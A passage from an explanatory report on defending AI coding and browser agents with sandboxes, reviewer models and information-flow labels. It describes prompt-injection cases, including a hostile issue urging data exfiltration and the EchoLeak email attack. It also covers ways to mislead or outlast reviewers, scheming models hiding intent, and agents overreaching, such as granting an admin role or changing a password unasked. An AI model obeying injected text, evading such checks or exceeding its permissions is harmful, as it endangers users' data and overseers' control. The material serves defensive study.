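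The protection also differs between operating systems. MXC uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, as Codex does, and a shared policy format can't add a feature that one of them lacks. On macOS, MXC rejects rules that allow or deny particular network destinations, and its documentation suggests using a separate proxy instead. An operator who writes one policy for laptops running different operating systems therefore has to check what each system enforces.

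GitHub (2026) uses MXC for the local sandbox in its Copilot coding agent, which it made generally available on October 7. The sandbox can restrict access to files, the internet, local networks, and the credentials that git and GitHub's command-line tool use. It can also cover local MCP servers where GitHub supports this. A company can require the sandbox and set policies that its developers can't weaken.

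### What confinement costs

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". The operator must configure each new capability, and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. This is a serious objection to sandboxing coding agents, because ordinary programming involves downloading packages, reading documentation and pushing changes to a server. The operator has to predict these needs or deal with each one when the sandbox blocks the agent.

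How often actions cross the sandbox boundary depends on the work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use at OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions crossed it. The other 93% or so ran without a prompt, but in manual mode a person would still have had to answer 720 requests. Many such requests are for mundane network calls or simple Python scripts.

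Trębacz and colleagues argue that this friction is a security problem. Frustrated users switch to full access to avoid prompts about a few actions, which removes the sandbox from every action. A strict default can therefore leave some users with less protection than a looser one would.

Operators can reduce the friction by making narrow exceptions. OpenAI suggests adding specific folders to the writable area, or letting specific commands run outside the sandbox, before loosening the sandbox for everything. MXC has an audit mode that runs a tool, records what it uses and writes a matching policy. This saves the developer from finding each blocked file by trial and error, but MXC turns the sandbox off for that run, so the tool must already be trustworthy.

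### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, gives examples of the company's internal settings. Administrators permit only the read-only and workspace-write modes, and employees who tire of approval prompts can't override this to get full access. A reviewer model handles requests to cross the sandbox boundary, which reduces the interruptions that might make employees want full access.

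Codex turns the network off by default, but OpenAI allows limited access when its staff use Codex. Its policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The sample settings allow OpenAI's domains and a Microsoft login service, and block a website where people share pasted text. Web searches can use only the cache.

The file settings are also broader than the defaults. The sample makes the whole `~/development` folder writable, so employees don't have to approve each project separately. If an employee keeps several projects there, an agent fixing one of them could also change the others.

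Codex can run certain common commands outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI's examples are all commands that only read information. They let Codex view and list pull requests on GitHub, and inspect programs running on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers. Codex recognises these commands by how they begin, and the sandbox doesn't limit what they do afterwards.

OpenAI also records users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network connections that Codex allows or blocks. When its security software flags something unusual, an AI system uses these records to help work out whether the agent was doing its job, had made a harmless mistake or needed investigating. Staff use them to see how often the network limits block the agent or trigger a prompt, and which settings need adjusting.

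## Having a second model review actions

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, but it doesn't check whether the user wanted the command to run. Anthropic describes an incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The task required Claude to assign some role, so blocking all role assignments would have made the task impossible. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews Claude Code's actions, stopped the assignment because the role gave far more access than the request called for.

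The main argument for a reviewer model is that it can compare an action with the request behind it. Anthropic's reviewer lets an agent force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, if the user said "force-push this branch", but not if the user said only "clean up the repo". A rule that matches the command's text treats both cases the same. A reviewer can also take earlier steps into account. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, a text rule checks only the command that starts the script, but the reviewer can check what the script does.

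A reviewer model also isn't subject to human fatigue. In a study Anthropic commissioned, people caught fewer dangerous commands the longer a session went on, while auto mode remained equally effective. Trębacz and colleagues argue that OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run, and developers can test and improve that decision on its own.

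### Three tiers in Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic described the design of auto mode in March 2026 and has changed parts of it since. Claude Code sorts each tool call into one of three tiers:

- **Reading and pre-approved actions** run immediately. Claude Code has a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches. The user's own allow rules also count, apart from the broad ones that auto mode suspends.
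- **Edits inside the project folder** also run without review. Reviewing each one would slow down routine coding, and the user can inspect the edits afterwards through version control. Some files are exceptions because they can change what runs later, such as git's own folder and the scripts that run when a shell starts. Edits to those go to the reviewer.
- **Almost everything else** goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, changes to files outside the project, and the launch of subagents.

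Even a narrow allow rule can let a harmful command skip the review, so Anthropic offers a setting that suspends all shell allow rules in auto mode. The reviewer then checks nearly every shell command, but the agent must wait for a decision on commands that would otherwise run immediately.

### From input probe to verdict

Auto mode has two layers. In the first, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans file contents, web pages, command output and replies from outside tools before they enter the agent's context. If something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning that tells the agent to treat the text as suspect and go back to what the user asked for. The agent still receives the text, so a false alarm does little harm, but the protection works only if the agent heeds the warning.

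The second layer is the reviewer, which checks what the agent does. Anthropic splits the reviewer's decision into two stages. In the first, the reviewer answers in one word, without reasoning, and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking." If it sees no reason to block the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the reviewer receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action runs.

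Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic runs the slower reasoning only on the rest. The two stages' prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the server can reuse most of the first stage's work. The second stage clears many harmless actions that the first had flagged, but it also clears a few dangerous ones.

In the coding example, the stranger's issue might contain an instruction to send the project's history to an outside server. The probe may flag the issue when the agent reads it. If the probe misses it and the agent obeys, the reviewer sees a command that would send private code to a server the user never mentioned. The attacker has to get past both layers, and the text that fooled the agent never reaches the reviewer.

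### The policy the reviewer applies

Part of the reviewer's prompt is the same for everyone. Under these shared instructions, the reviewer must judge an action by its real effect, not by how the command is worded, and treat a chain of commands as one action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question and doesn't give the agent permission to make the change.

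The operator can customise the rest. In March, the prompt had three slots, for what to trust, what to block and what to exempt. The current version divides the blocks into two kinds, and the reviewer applies the rules in this order:

1. Hard denies block an action even if the user asks for it. The built-in one covers sending data to places outside the trusted environment.
2. Soft denies block other risky actions, such as force-pushing or deploying to production, unless one of the next two steps lifts the block.
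3. Exceptions lift soft denies for routine cases.
4. An explicit request from the user lifts any remaining soft deny, but only if it describes the exact action.

By default, the reviewer trusts only the project folder and the remote servers that its repository was connected to when the session started. It treats a company's other repositories and storage as external until the operator lists them as trusted, so new users can expect some false alarms.

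In March, Anthropic's defaults blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch. They now allow pushes to nearly any branch of the current repository, including the main one, although the reviewer still checks what a push contains. In the coding example, the agent could put its fix on the main branch before a person has read it, unless the repository has its own protection or the developer adds an ask rule.

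Operators write these policies in ordinary prose, "the way you would describe your infrastructure to a new engineer." This makes them easy to write but weaker than permission rules. A developer can add an exception that overrides a company's soft deny. An operator who writes a new list of soft denies without the entry that keeps the defaults loses every built-in soft deny.

Claude Code ignores reviewer settings stored in the project's settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise include settings that exempt it from the rules. But the reviewer reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that projects often include, so someone who can edit that file may be able to influence the reviewer.

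The user can also set limits in conversation. If the user types "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides the work is ready. But the reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time, so it too can lose an instruction when Claude Code summarises a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

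### Reviewing subagents

Auto mode checks a subagent's task before handing it over and checks the work after the subagent finishes. The first check can stop the subagent from starting. While the subagent runs, its actions go through the same three tiers, even if its developer gave it a looser permission mode.

The final check also covers the subagent's report. If the reviewer finds a problem, the coordinating agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. This preserves useful work after a false alarm, but it also lets a hijacked subagent's text reach another agent. The coordinating agent's own actions then go through the usual tiers. The reviewer also checks messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them.

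### Auto-review at the edge of the Codex sandbox

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer with a smaller role. The Codex agent works inside a sandbox, where routine actions aren't reviewed. When the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox, it requests approval, and Codex sends the request to a reviewer agent instead of the user. The reviewer returns a decision with its reasons. If it approves, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user.

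These requests include running a command outside the sandbox, making a blocked network connection, and editing files outside the writable folders. Some calls to MCP tools and apps also need review, as does opening a new website in Codex's browser. The user still decides which desktop apps Codex may operate.

In OpenAI's Auto-review, a reviewer model answers only the requests that would otherwise have gone to a person. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant." Turning it on doesn't add writable folders, enable network access or unlock protected folders such as `.git`.

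The reviewer's policy, which OpenAI publishes with Codex's source code, is meant to stop four main kinds of action: sending private data to untrusted places, searching for credentials, weakening security in a broad or lasting way, and causing serious damage that may be irreversible. The reviewer may still approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. Companies can replace part of the policy, and their version takes precedence over an individual user's.

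Placing the reviewer at the sandbox boundary keeps the number of reviews low, but it misses harm the agent can do inside the sandbox. In the coding example, the agent could delete source files that the developer hadn't committed to version control. The Codex sandbox lets the agent write to the project folder, so the deletion wouldn't go to the reviewer. In auto mode, a shell command that deleted those files would normally go to the reviewer, whose default rules block permanently destroying files that existed before the session.

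If auto mode's reviewer wrongly approves a command and the user hasn't turned on Claude Code's sandbox, the command runs with all of the developer's access. Operators can use the reviewer and the sandbox together. The agent then lists the network hosts a command needs, and the reviewer judges the list along with the command. If it approves, those hosts are opened for that command only.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

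In Chrome's agent, a planning model reads web pages and proposes each action. Any page may contain hostile text in an advertisement or a customer review. Parker explains that a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal and vetoes it if not. The Critic sees only metadata about the action and none of the unfiltered web content, so a page can't manipulate it directly. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes the same arrangement in Chrome's auto browse feature in August.

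Parker illustrates the design with an agent shopping for a T-shirt. The planning model proposes adding a shirt to the cart, and the Critic approves because this fits the task. If a malicious review led the planning model to propose opening the user's bank account, the Critic could detect the mismatch without reading the review. If the page instead led the planning model to choose an overpriced shirt, the manipulation would be harder to catch, because the action would look much like any other purchase and the Critic couldn't read the page to compare prices.

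A variant of the Critic checks whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent goes there, as part of Chrome's limits on which sites the agent may use. A separate classifier checks every page for planted instructions while the planning model runs. Anthropic's probe only warns the agent about suspect text, but Chrome's classifier can stop actions based on such text.

### What the reviewer may read

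| Design | Where the gate sits | What the reviewer reads | What it doesn't receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode | Before most shell commands, web requests and other actions in the third tier | The user's messages, CLAUDE.md, and tool calls other than simple lookups | The agent's prose, its descriptions of tool calls, and their results |
| Auto-review | At the edge of the sandbox | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and results, and the exact request | The agent's hidden reasoning |
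| User Alignment Critic | Before each action in the browser | The user's goal and metadata about the action | Unfiltered web content |

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the reviewer judges what the agent did and isn't swayed by the agent's justifications. The agent might otherwise write that the user had "implicitly approved" the action earlier, or that the thing it was about to delete was its own.

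The filtering removes tool results because hostile text gets in through them. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The reviewer never sees the file, but doesn't need to, because nothing the user asked for involves sending passwords to that address. Anthropic describes this filtering for review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews the actions instead.

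Anthropic tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. When the reviewer also saw the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real cases of overreach. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more chance to influence the reviewer. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

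Without the results, the reviewer often can't determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. If the agent runs a command to check whether a repository is public, the reviewer doesn't receive the answer, so the user may have to supply it. The reviewer also blocks some forced deletions because the command gives the folder as a variable and the reviewer doesn't have its value. The agent can try again with the full path written out.

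Anthropic has since added other ways to give the reviewer some of this information. Before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself checks the state of the repository and passes what it finds to the reviewer. Operators can also write a hook that adds a note about a tool's result.

OpenAI made the opposite choice and lets its reviewer see tool results, so the reviewer could trace the job's name back to the list. It can also run read-only checks when it needs more context, though it rarely does. However, a hostile passage in a tool result can reach both the agent and the reviewer. OpenAI's testers found cases where they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but Trębacz and colleagues don't explain how, so tool results may not have been the cause.

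All three designs depend on knowing what the user wants, so the user's messages strongly influence what the reviewer allows. *Ajar* (2026) tested this in auto mode by telling the agent to make particular tool calls. When the instruction was in the system prompt, auto mode judged each call, and its verdicts varied. When the same instruction was in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call tested. This is reasonable if the user wrote the instruction, but people also paste in text written by others. If the developer in the coding example copied the stranger's issue into the chat, the reviewer might mistake the stranger's instructions for the developer's.

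### After a refusal or an error

When auto mode refuses an action, the agent receives a reason, which in most sessions is just the name of the rule the action broke. Claude Code also instructs the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. So after a mistaken refusal, the agent usually needs only one more attempt, and the session continues.

After the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. This is meant to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. In March, Claude Code ended the run if nobody was there to ask. In the current version, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working, so an unattended agent could keep looking for a variant of the action that the reviewer will approve.

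Codex gives its agent a similar instruction and ends the current turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer refused 7 of 720 requests. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

A Codex user can also override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. In Chrome, the Critic gives the planning model feedback so it can change its plan, and the planning model can return control to the user after repeated failures.

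If the reviewer fails to answer, auto mode blocks the action, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. If the reviewer isn't available to check a subagent's report, however, Claude Code delivers the report with an instruction for the coordinating agent to verify the work. Codex reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Parker doesn't describe what Chrome does if the Critic fails to answer.

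### What a reviewer can't guarantee

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents its reviewer as a firm security boundary. Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk", because it relies on a model's classifications. OpenAI says Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and can make mistakes, especially when someone is trying to deceive it. A reviewer has to interpret each request and may do so wrongly, whereas a working network block stops every connection it covers, however persuasive the reason for making it.

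The reviewer also has to predict what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems for coding agents in a test environment that can undo a command if the approver blocks it, so the approver can judge the command by its consequences. Undoing a command would help with deleted files, but no environment can take back data already sent to an outside server.

OpenAI also says Auto-review isn't meant to address one of the four causes of dangerous actions, a model that pursues its own goals. Trębacz and colleagues write that it "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming", where a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage through actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. They recommend additional safeguards, including monitoring the agent's reasoning.

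Anthropic is somewhat more optimistic about its own design. Its reviewer ignores the agent's reasoning, so a model gains nothing by hiding bad intentions if the action itself breaks a rule. The reviewer would stop a scheming model from openly deleting a production database, but not from taking harmful actions that each looked like ordinary work. Anthropic also considers it necessary to monitor the model's reasoning alongside this review.

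## Fixing rules on where data may flow

An attacker may get a reviewer model to approve a request by wording it cleverly, but wording has no effect on a rule that depends only on where data came from and where it is going. If untrusted text can never trigger a consequential action, an attacker who completely fools the model still gains little. The guiding principle of *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions."

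Like David C, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would rather limit the damage from manipulation than rely on a model to resist every attempt. They note that researchers have tried for more than a decade to protect image classifiers against deliberately altered images and have not solved the problem. Limiting the damage requires the agent to give up some abilities. They think an agent built to handle any task is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models.

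### Three abilities that are dangerous together

The simplest rules limit which abilities one agent can have at the same time. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending private data out. If the agent lacks any one of them, it has no private data to leak, never reads the attacker's text, or can't send anything out.

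Users can create the danger by connecting tools that are harmless on their own. An email tool gives an agent both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can send the user a message. Almost any tool that makes web requests can then send the data out, even if it only loads an image. Willison describes a single GitHub MCP server that could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route for sending data out, but they can't control which tools a user combines.

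Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's email and documents, had this combination in 2025. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes a flaw that let an outsider take data from it by sending a single email. The victim didn't have to click anything, and the attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection. The data at risk included chat histories and company documents, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious exploitation. Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January (Willison, 2025), and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May.

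Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule and extends it from theft to other kinds of damage. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check has to validate them.

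Meta's main example is an assistant that manages an inbox. Its developer could let it read only mail from trusted senders, which removes A. Running it in a test environment with no real data removes B. To remove C, the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. An agent can also change which of the three it has partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

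The coding agent has all three properties, since it reads a stranger's issue, can see private code, and can push changes or use the network. For a coding agent that works on internal systems, Meta suggests removing property A. Software filters text by its author before the agent reads it, and a person can release text that the filter wrongly holds back. The agent then couldn't read the stranger's issue until someone released it.

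Meta doesn't offer the rule as protection against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule is also coarse, because it applies to a whole session. An agent that has read one line from a stranger faces the same restrictions as an agent that has read only text from strangers.

### Six ways to limit what untrusted text can influence

More precise designs let an agent read untrusted text and still act, but restrict how the text can affect the action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, in which "LLM" stands for large language model:

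| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into a call |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
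| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Change the values that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools | Change the text that the program passes on |
| Context-minimization | Software removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its reply | If it is in the request, influence the first action but not the reply |

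Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add another call or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents. Under map-reduce, an assistant that collects invoices has a separate model check each file. A hostile file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't make the assistant open other files.

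Of the six patterns, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply only the dual LLM to software engineering agents.

### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a two-model design for assistants that can access a user's private data and tools. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted text. When the task involves such text, a quarantined model without tools reads it.

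Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as `VAR` and gives the privileged model only the name, so the attacker's text never reaches the model that chooses the tool calls. The privileged model can then call an email tool with `VAR` as the recipient, and the orchestrator fills in the real address when it makes the call.

An attacker who can't change the plan may still be able to change a value in it. Willison later used the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. If the quarantined model looks for Bob's address in the meeting notes, and a hostile line there gives the attacker's address instead, the assistant follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

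CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers and others introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this weakness. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a Python-like language. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities, but they aren't the access tokens that Hardy proposed. The operator's policies are Python functions, which the interpreter evaluates at each tool call, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. In Bob's case, a policy can check whether the recipient may read the document. The attacker may not, so the interpreter doesn't send it.

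The privileged model has to write the program before it sees any results, so it needs the format of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports reasonable performance only when the tool descriptions include these formats. Adding them is a one-time job for a given set of tools, but it doesn't help with a request such as "do what the email asks", where the right steps depend on text that the privileged model never sees.

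### Labels for trust and confidentiality

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that is more flexible. It lets the planning model read untrusted data when necessary, and then restricts what the agent can do. To make this possible, FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data:

- **The trust label** is T for trusted or U for untrusted.
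- **The confidentiality label** is the set of people who may read the data.

When the agent derives new data *z* from *x* and *y*, FIDES gives *z* the join of their labels, written ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*). The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For trust, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, the join is the intersection of the two sets of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

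A language model might use any part of its context when it writes, so FIDES labels the model's output with the join of everything in the context. Before a tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with the policy for that tool. There are two basic policies:

1. **Trusted action.** A consequential call can run only if the agent chose it in a trusted context.
2. **Permitted flow.** A call that sends data can run only if every recipient may read that data. If *S* is the set of permitted readers and *R* is the set of recipients, this means *R* ⊆ *S*.

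The permitted-flow policy doesn't stop a hijacked agent from acting, but it limits who can receive the data. For tools that send data, an operator can require both policies or accept either one. Accepting either policy lets a user share a confidential file with someone new, because an agent's decision in a trusted context presumably reflects the user's wishes.

If the planning model read every email directly, its context would soon become untrusted, and FIDES would block many tools for the rest of the session. FIDES therefore hides data in a variable when reading it would make the context's label more restrictive. The planning model can ask a quarantined model about the hidden data and limit the answer to a particular form.

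For example, a user might ask an assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model first answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the details into another variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planning model reading it. Hostile text can influence the yes-or-no answer, but one bit is too small to hold an instruction. The operator's policy can therefore let the agent act on that answer.

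### Labels on the coding agent's data

In the coding example, an operator might label the data like this:

| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private source code | Trusted | The team |
| The stranger's issue | Untrusted | Everyone |
| A password file | Trusted | The developer |
| A context containing the code and the issue | Untrusted | The team |

The session starts with the developer's request, so its context is trusted. When the agent fetches the issue, FIDES hides the text in a variable, which keeps the context trusted but also hides the bug description from the planning model. The quarantined model could pick the affected file from a fixed list, which might be enough for a simple bug. Otherwise the planning model has to read the description, which makes the context untrusted.

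From then on, the trusted-action policy blocks a push unless the developer approves it, even if the fix is correct. The permitted-flow policy prevents the agent from sending the code to a stranger's server. It also blocks a reply on the public issue, because everyone could read the reply and only the team may read the code.

A shell command's output is difficult to label because FIDES gives a tool's result the join of the labels on everything the tool may have read. The command may have read the password file, so only the developer could read its output. A sandbox that keeps the command away from that file would allow a less restrictive label.

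### Tasks completed with and without the rules

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence. None succeeded against FIDES, though this count leaves out actions that the policies deliberately allowed and attacks that only changed the agent's answer. With the policy checks turned off, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planning model could open a variable and then use any tool.

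The checks also blocked legitimate work. The following table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack, using o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024:

| Environment | No defence | Label checks alone | FIDES with label checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

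Hiding data in variables recovered much of the loss everywhere except on travel tasks. Many travel tools can run in an untrusted context anyway, so the variables only made those tasks harder.

The losses were largest in banking and Slack, where more than 40% of the tasks depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. For example, a user may ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Fixing a bug from a stranger's description is the same kind of task, so a coding agent would probably lose more than an office assistant.

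In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss in task completion from designs such as FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30% on AgentDojo, but they consider the usual comparison with agents that lack such rules unfair. In practice, those agents often have to stop for approval before consequential actions, so their completion rates hold only if a person is there to answer.

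Their own design, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES. The planning model knows the labels and policies, and has to explain why it needs to open a variable. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text as trusted. If an email contains ten to-do items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. With GPT-5, the results on AgentDojo were:

| Agent | Completed without any approval | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals across completed tasks |
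| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No labels | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Label checks alone | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

On this benchmark, GPT-5 could follow the rules without completing fewer tasks. It completed about as many with PRUDENTIA and no approvals as it did without labels and with unlimited approvals. In the same comparison, the smaller o4-mini completed 59.4% of tasks with PRUDENTIA and 70.1% without labels. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as label checks alone, though Kolluri and colleagues hadn't yet tried to reduce this.

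They also tested browser agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted an agent without labels in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, and never diverted PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA also needed no approvals, but these tasks were easy for such a design because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading any untrusted text.

In the coding example, if the developer endorses the issue, the context stays trusted, and PRUDENTIA's policies let the agent both push changes and send data out. A developer who endorses the issue without noticing a hostile instruction in it therefore removes the protection against both.

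*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies similar rules to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. These agents normally look again after every click, which conflicts with planning everything beforehand. The planner therefore writes a plan with branches for foreseeable situations, and a separate model reads the screen to determine which branch applies. Hostile text can't add a step to the plan, but it may cause the screen-reading model to choose the branch that the attacker prefers. The design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

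Ji and colleagues label agents, tools and databases instead of individual pieces of data. Their system, SEAgent, tracks how information flows between them, including in messages between agents, and blocks any flow that a policy forbids. They report that no benchmark attack succeeded and that agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection.

CaMeL also requires a model that can write a working program. In a case study from *CapLite* (2026), CaMeL with a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, made 30 model calls without running any tools. CapLite, a defence for small models, doesn't rely on them to write any of the security rules.

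### What the rules don't catch

As with a read-only agent, hostile text can slant an answer without triggering an action. In one AgentDojo attack, planted text tells the agent to recommend a particular place as gorgeous and worth a visit. FIDES doesn't block this, because the agent only writes an answer. The recommendation keeps its untrusted label, so an interface could warn the user, but the user would still have to heed the warning. *CapLite* describes a similar case where the agent makes no changes and the planted instruction affects only its final answer.

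False data can also corrupt an action already in the plan. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests CaMeL with GPT-5.2 against attacks that falsify data instead of giving instructions. Without CaMeL, 49.1% of the attacks succeeded. Separating the two models reduced this to 25.0%. Adding data-flow tracking reduced it only to 23.1%, because a fault in the implementation dropped the untrusted label when the quarantined model extracted a value. A strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, stopped every attack.

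FIDES doesn't prevent indirect leaks of confidential data. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may infer something about the data behind its choices. Costa and colleagues decided that preventing this would restrict agents too much. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, identifies another gap in CaMeL, where flows that are each permitted may still cause harm in combination.

The labels also don't show whether an action is sensible. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts but not the descriptions, which were hidden because they were untrusted. It decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without checking the description. The change passed every check because no untrusted text had influenced the decision. Kolluri and colleagues accept that flow rules can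 replace human approval only as a defence against attacks, not as a check on the agent's own errors.

### Who writes the labels and policies

Someone has to decide which data is trustworthy, who may read it, and what each tool may do with it. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a real operator has no such list of attacks. They also worked out who could read an email from its sender and recipients, though someone might have shared it more widely. They chose policies for 27 tools, and a company with hundreds would have much more to decide. One wrong label could let an attack through or block ordinary work.

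CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA treat the user and the tools as trusted. If the developer pastes the stranger's issue into the chat, the text normally gets a trusted label, so the trusted-action policy doesn't restrict what it can influence. An MCP server with hostile instructions in its tool descriptions is also outside their threat models.

Operators may want to relax some labels so that agents can do more, for example by marking a document as trusted after a classifier finds no planted instructions in it. Costa and colleagues warn that this can weaken the guarantee, since security would again depend on a model's output. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists how to relax labels safely as an open problem, along with the overhead of tracking them.

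### Limits on websites and links in Chrome and ChatGPT

Google and OpenAI use related rules in products that don't require users to label anything. Browsers normally stop a page on one website from reading what the user has open on another, but an agent that works across several sites could carry data between them. Chrome addresses this with Agent Origin Sets, which limit the agent to origins (roughly, websites) relevant to its task.

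In the full design Parker describes, Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each session. The agent can read origins on the first list but not act on them. It can also click and type on origins on the second list, and it can pass data only to these. Chrome doesn't show the model content from any other origin, such as an unrelated advertisement embedded in a page. The planning model can propose new sites, but a separate gating function that is never exposed to untrusted web content must approve them. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can carry private data.

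The first version, from December 2025, tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. In August 2026, Berschadski said the purpose was to keep a compromised agent away from unrelated sites where the user is logged in.

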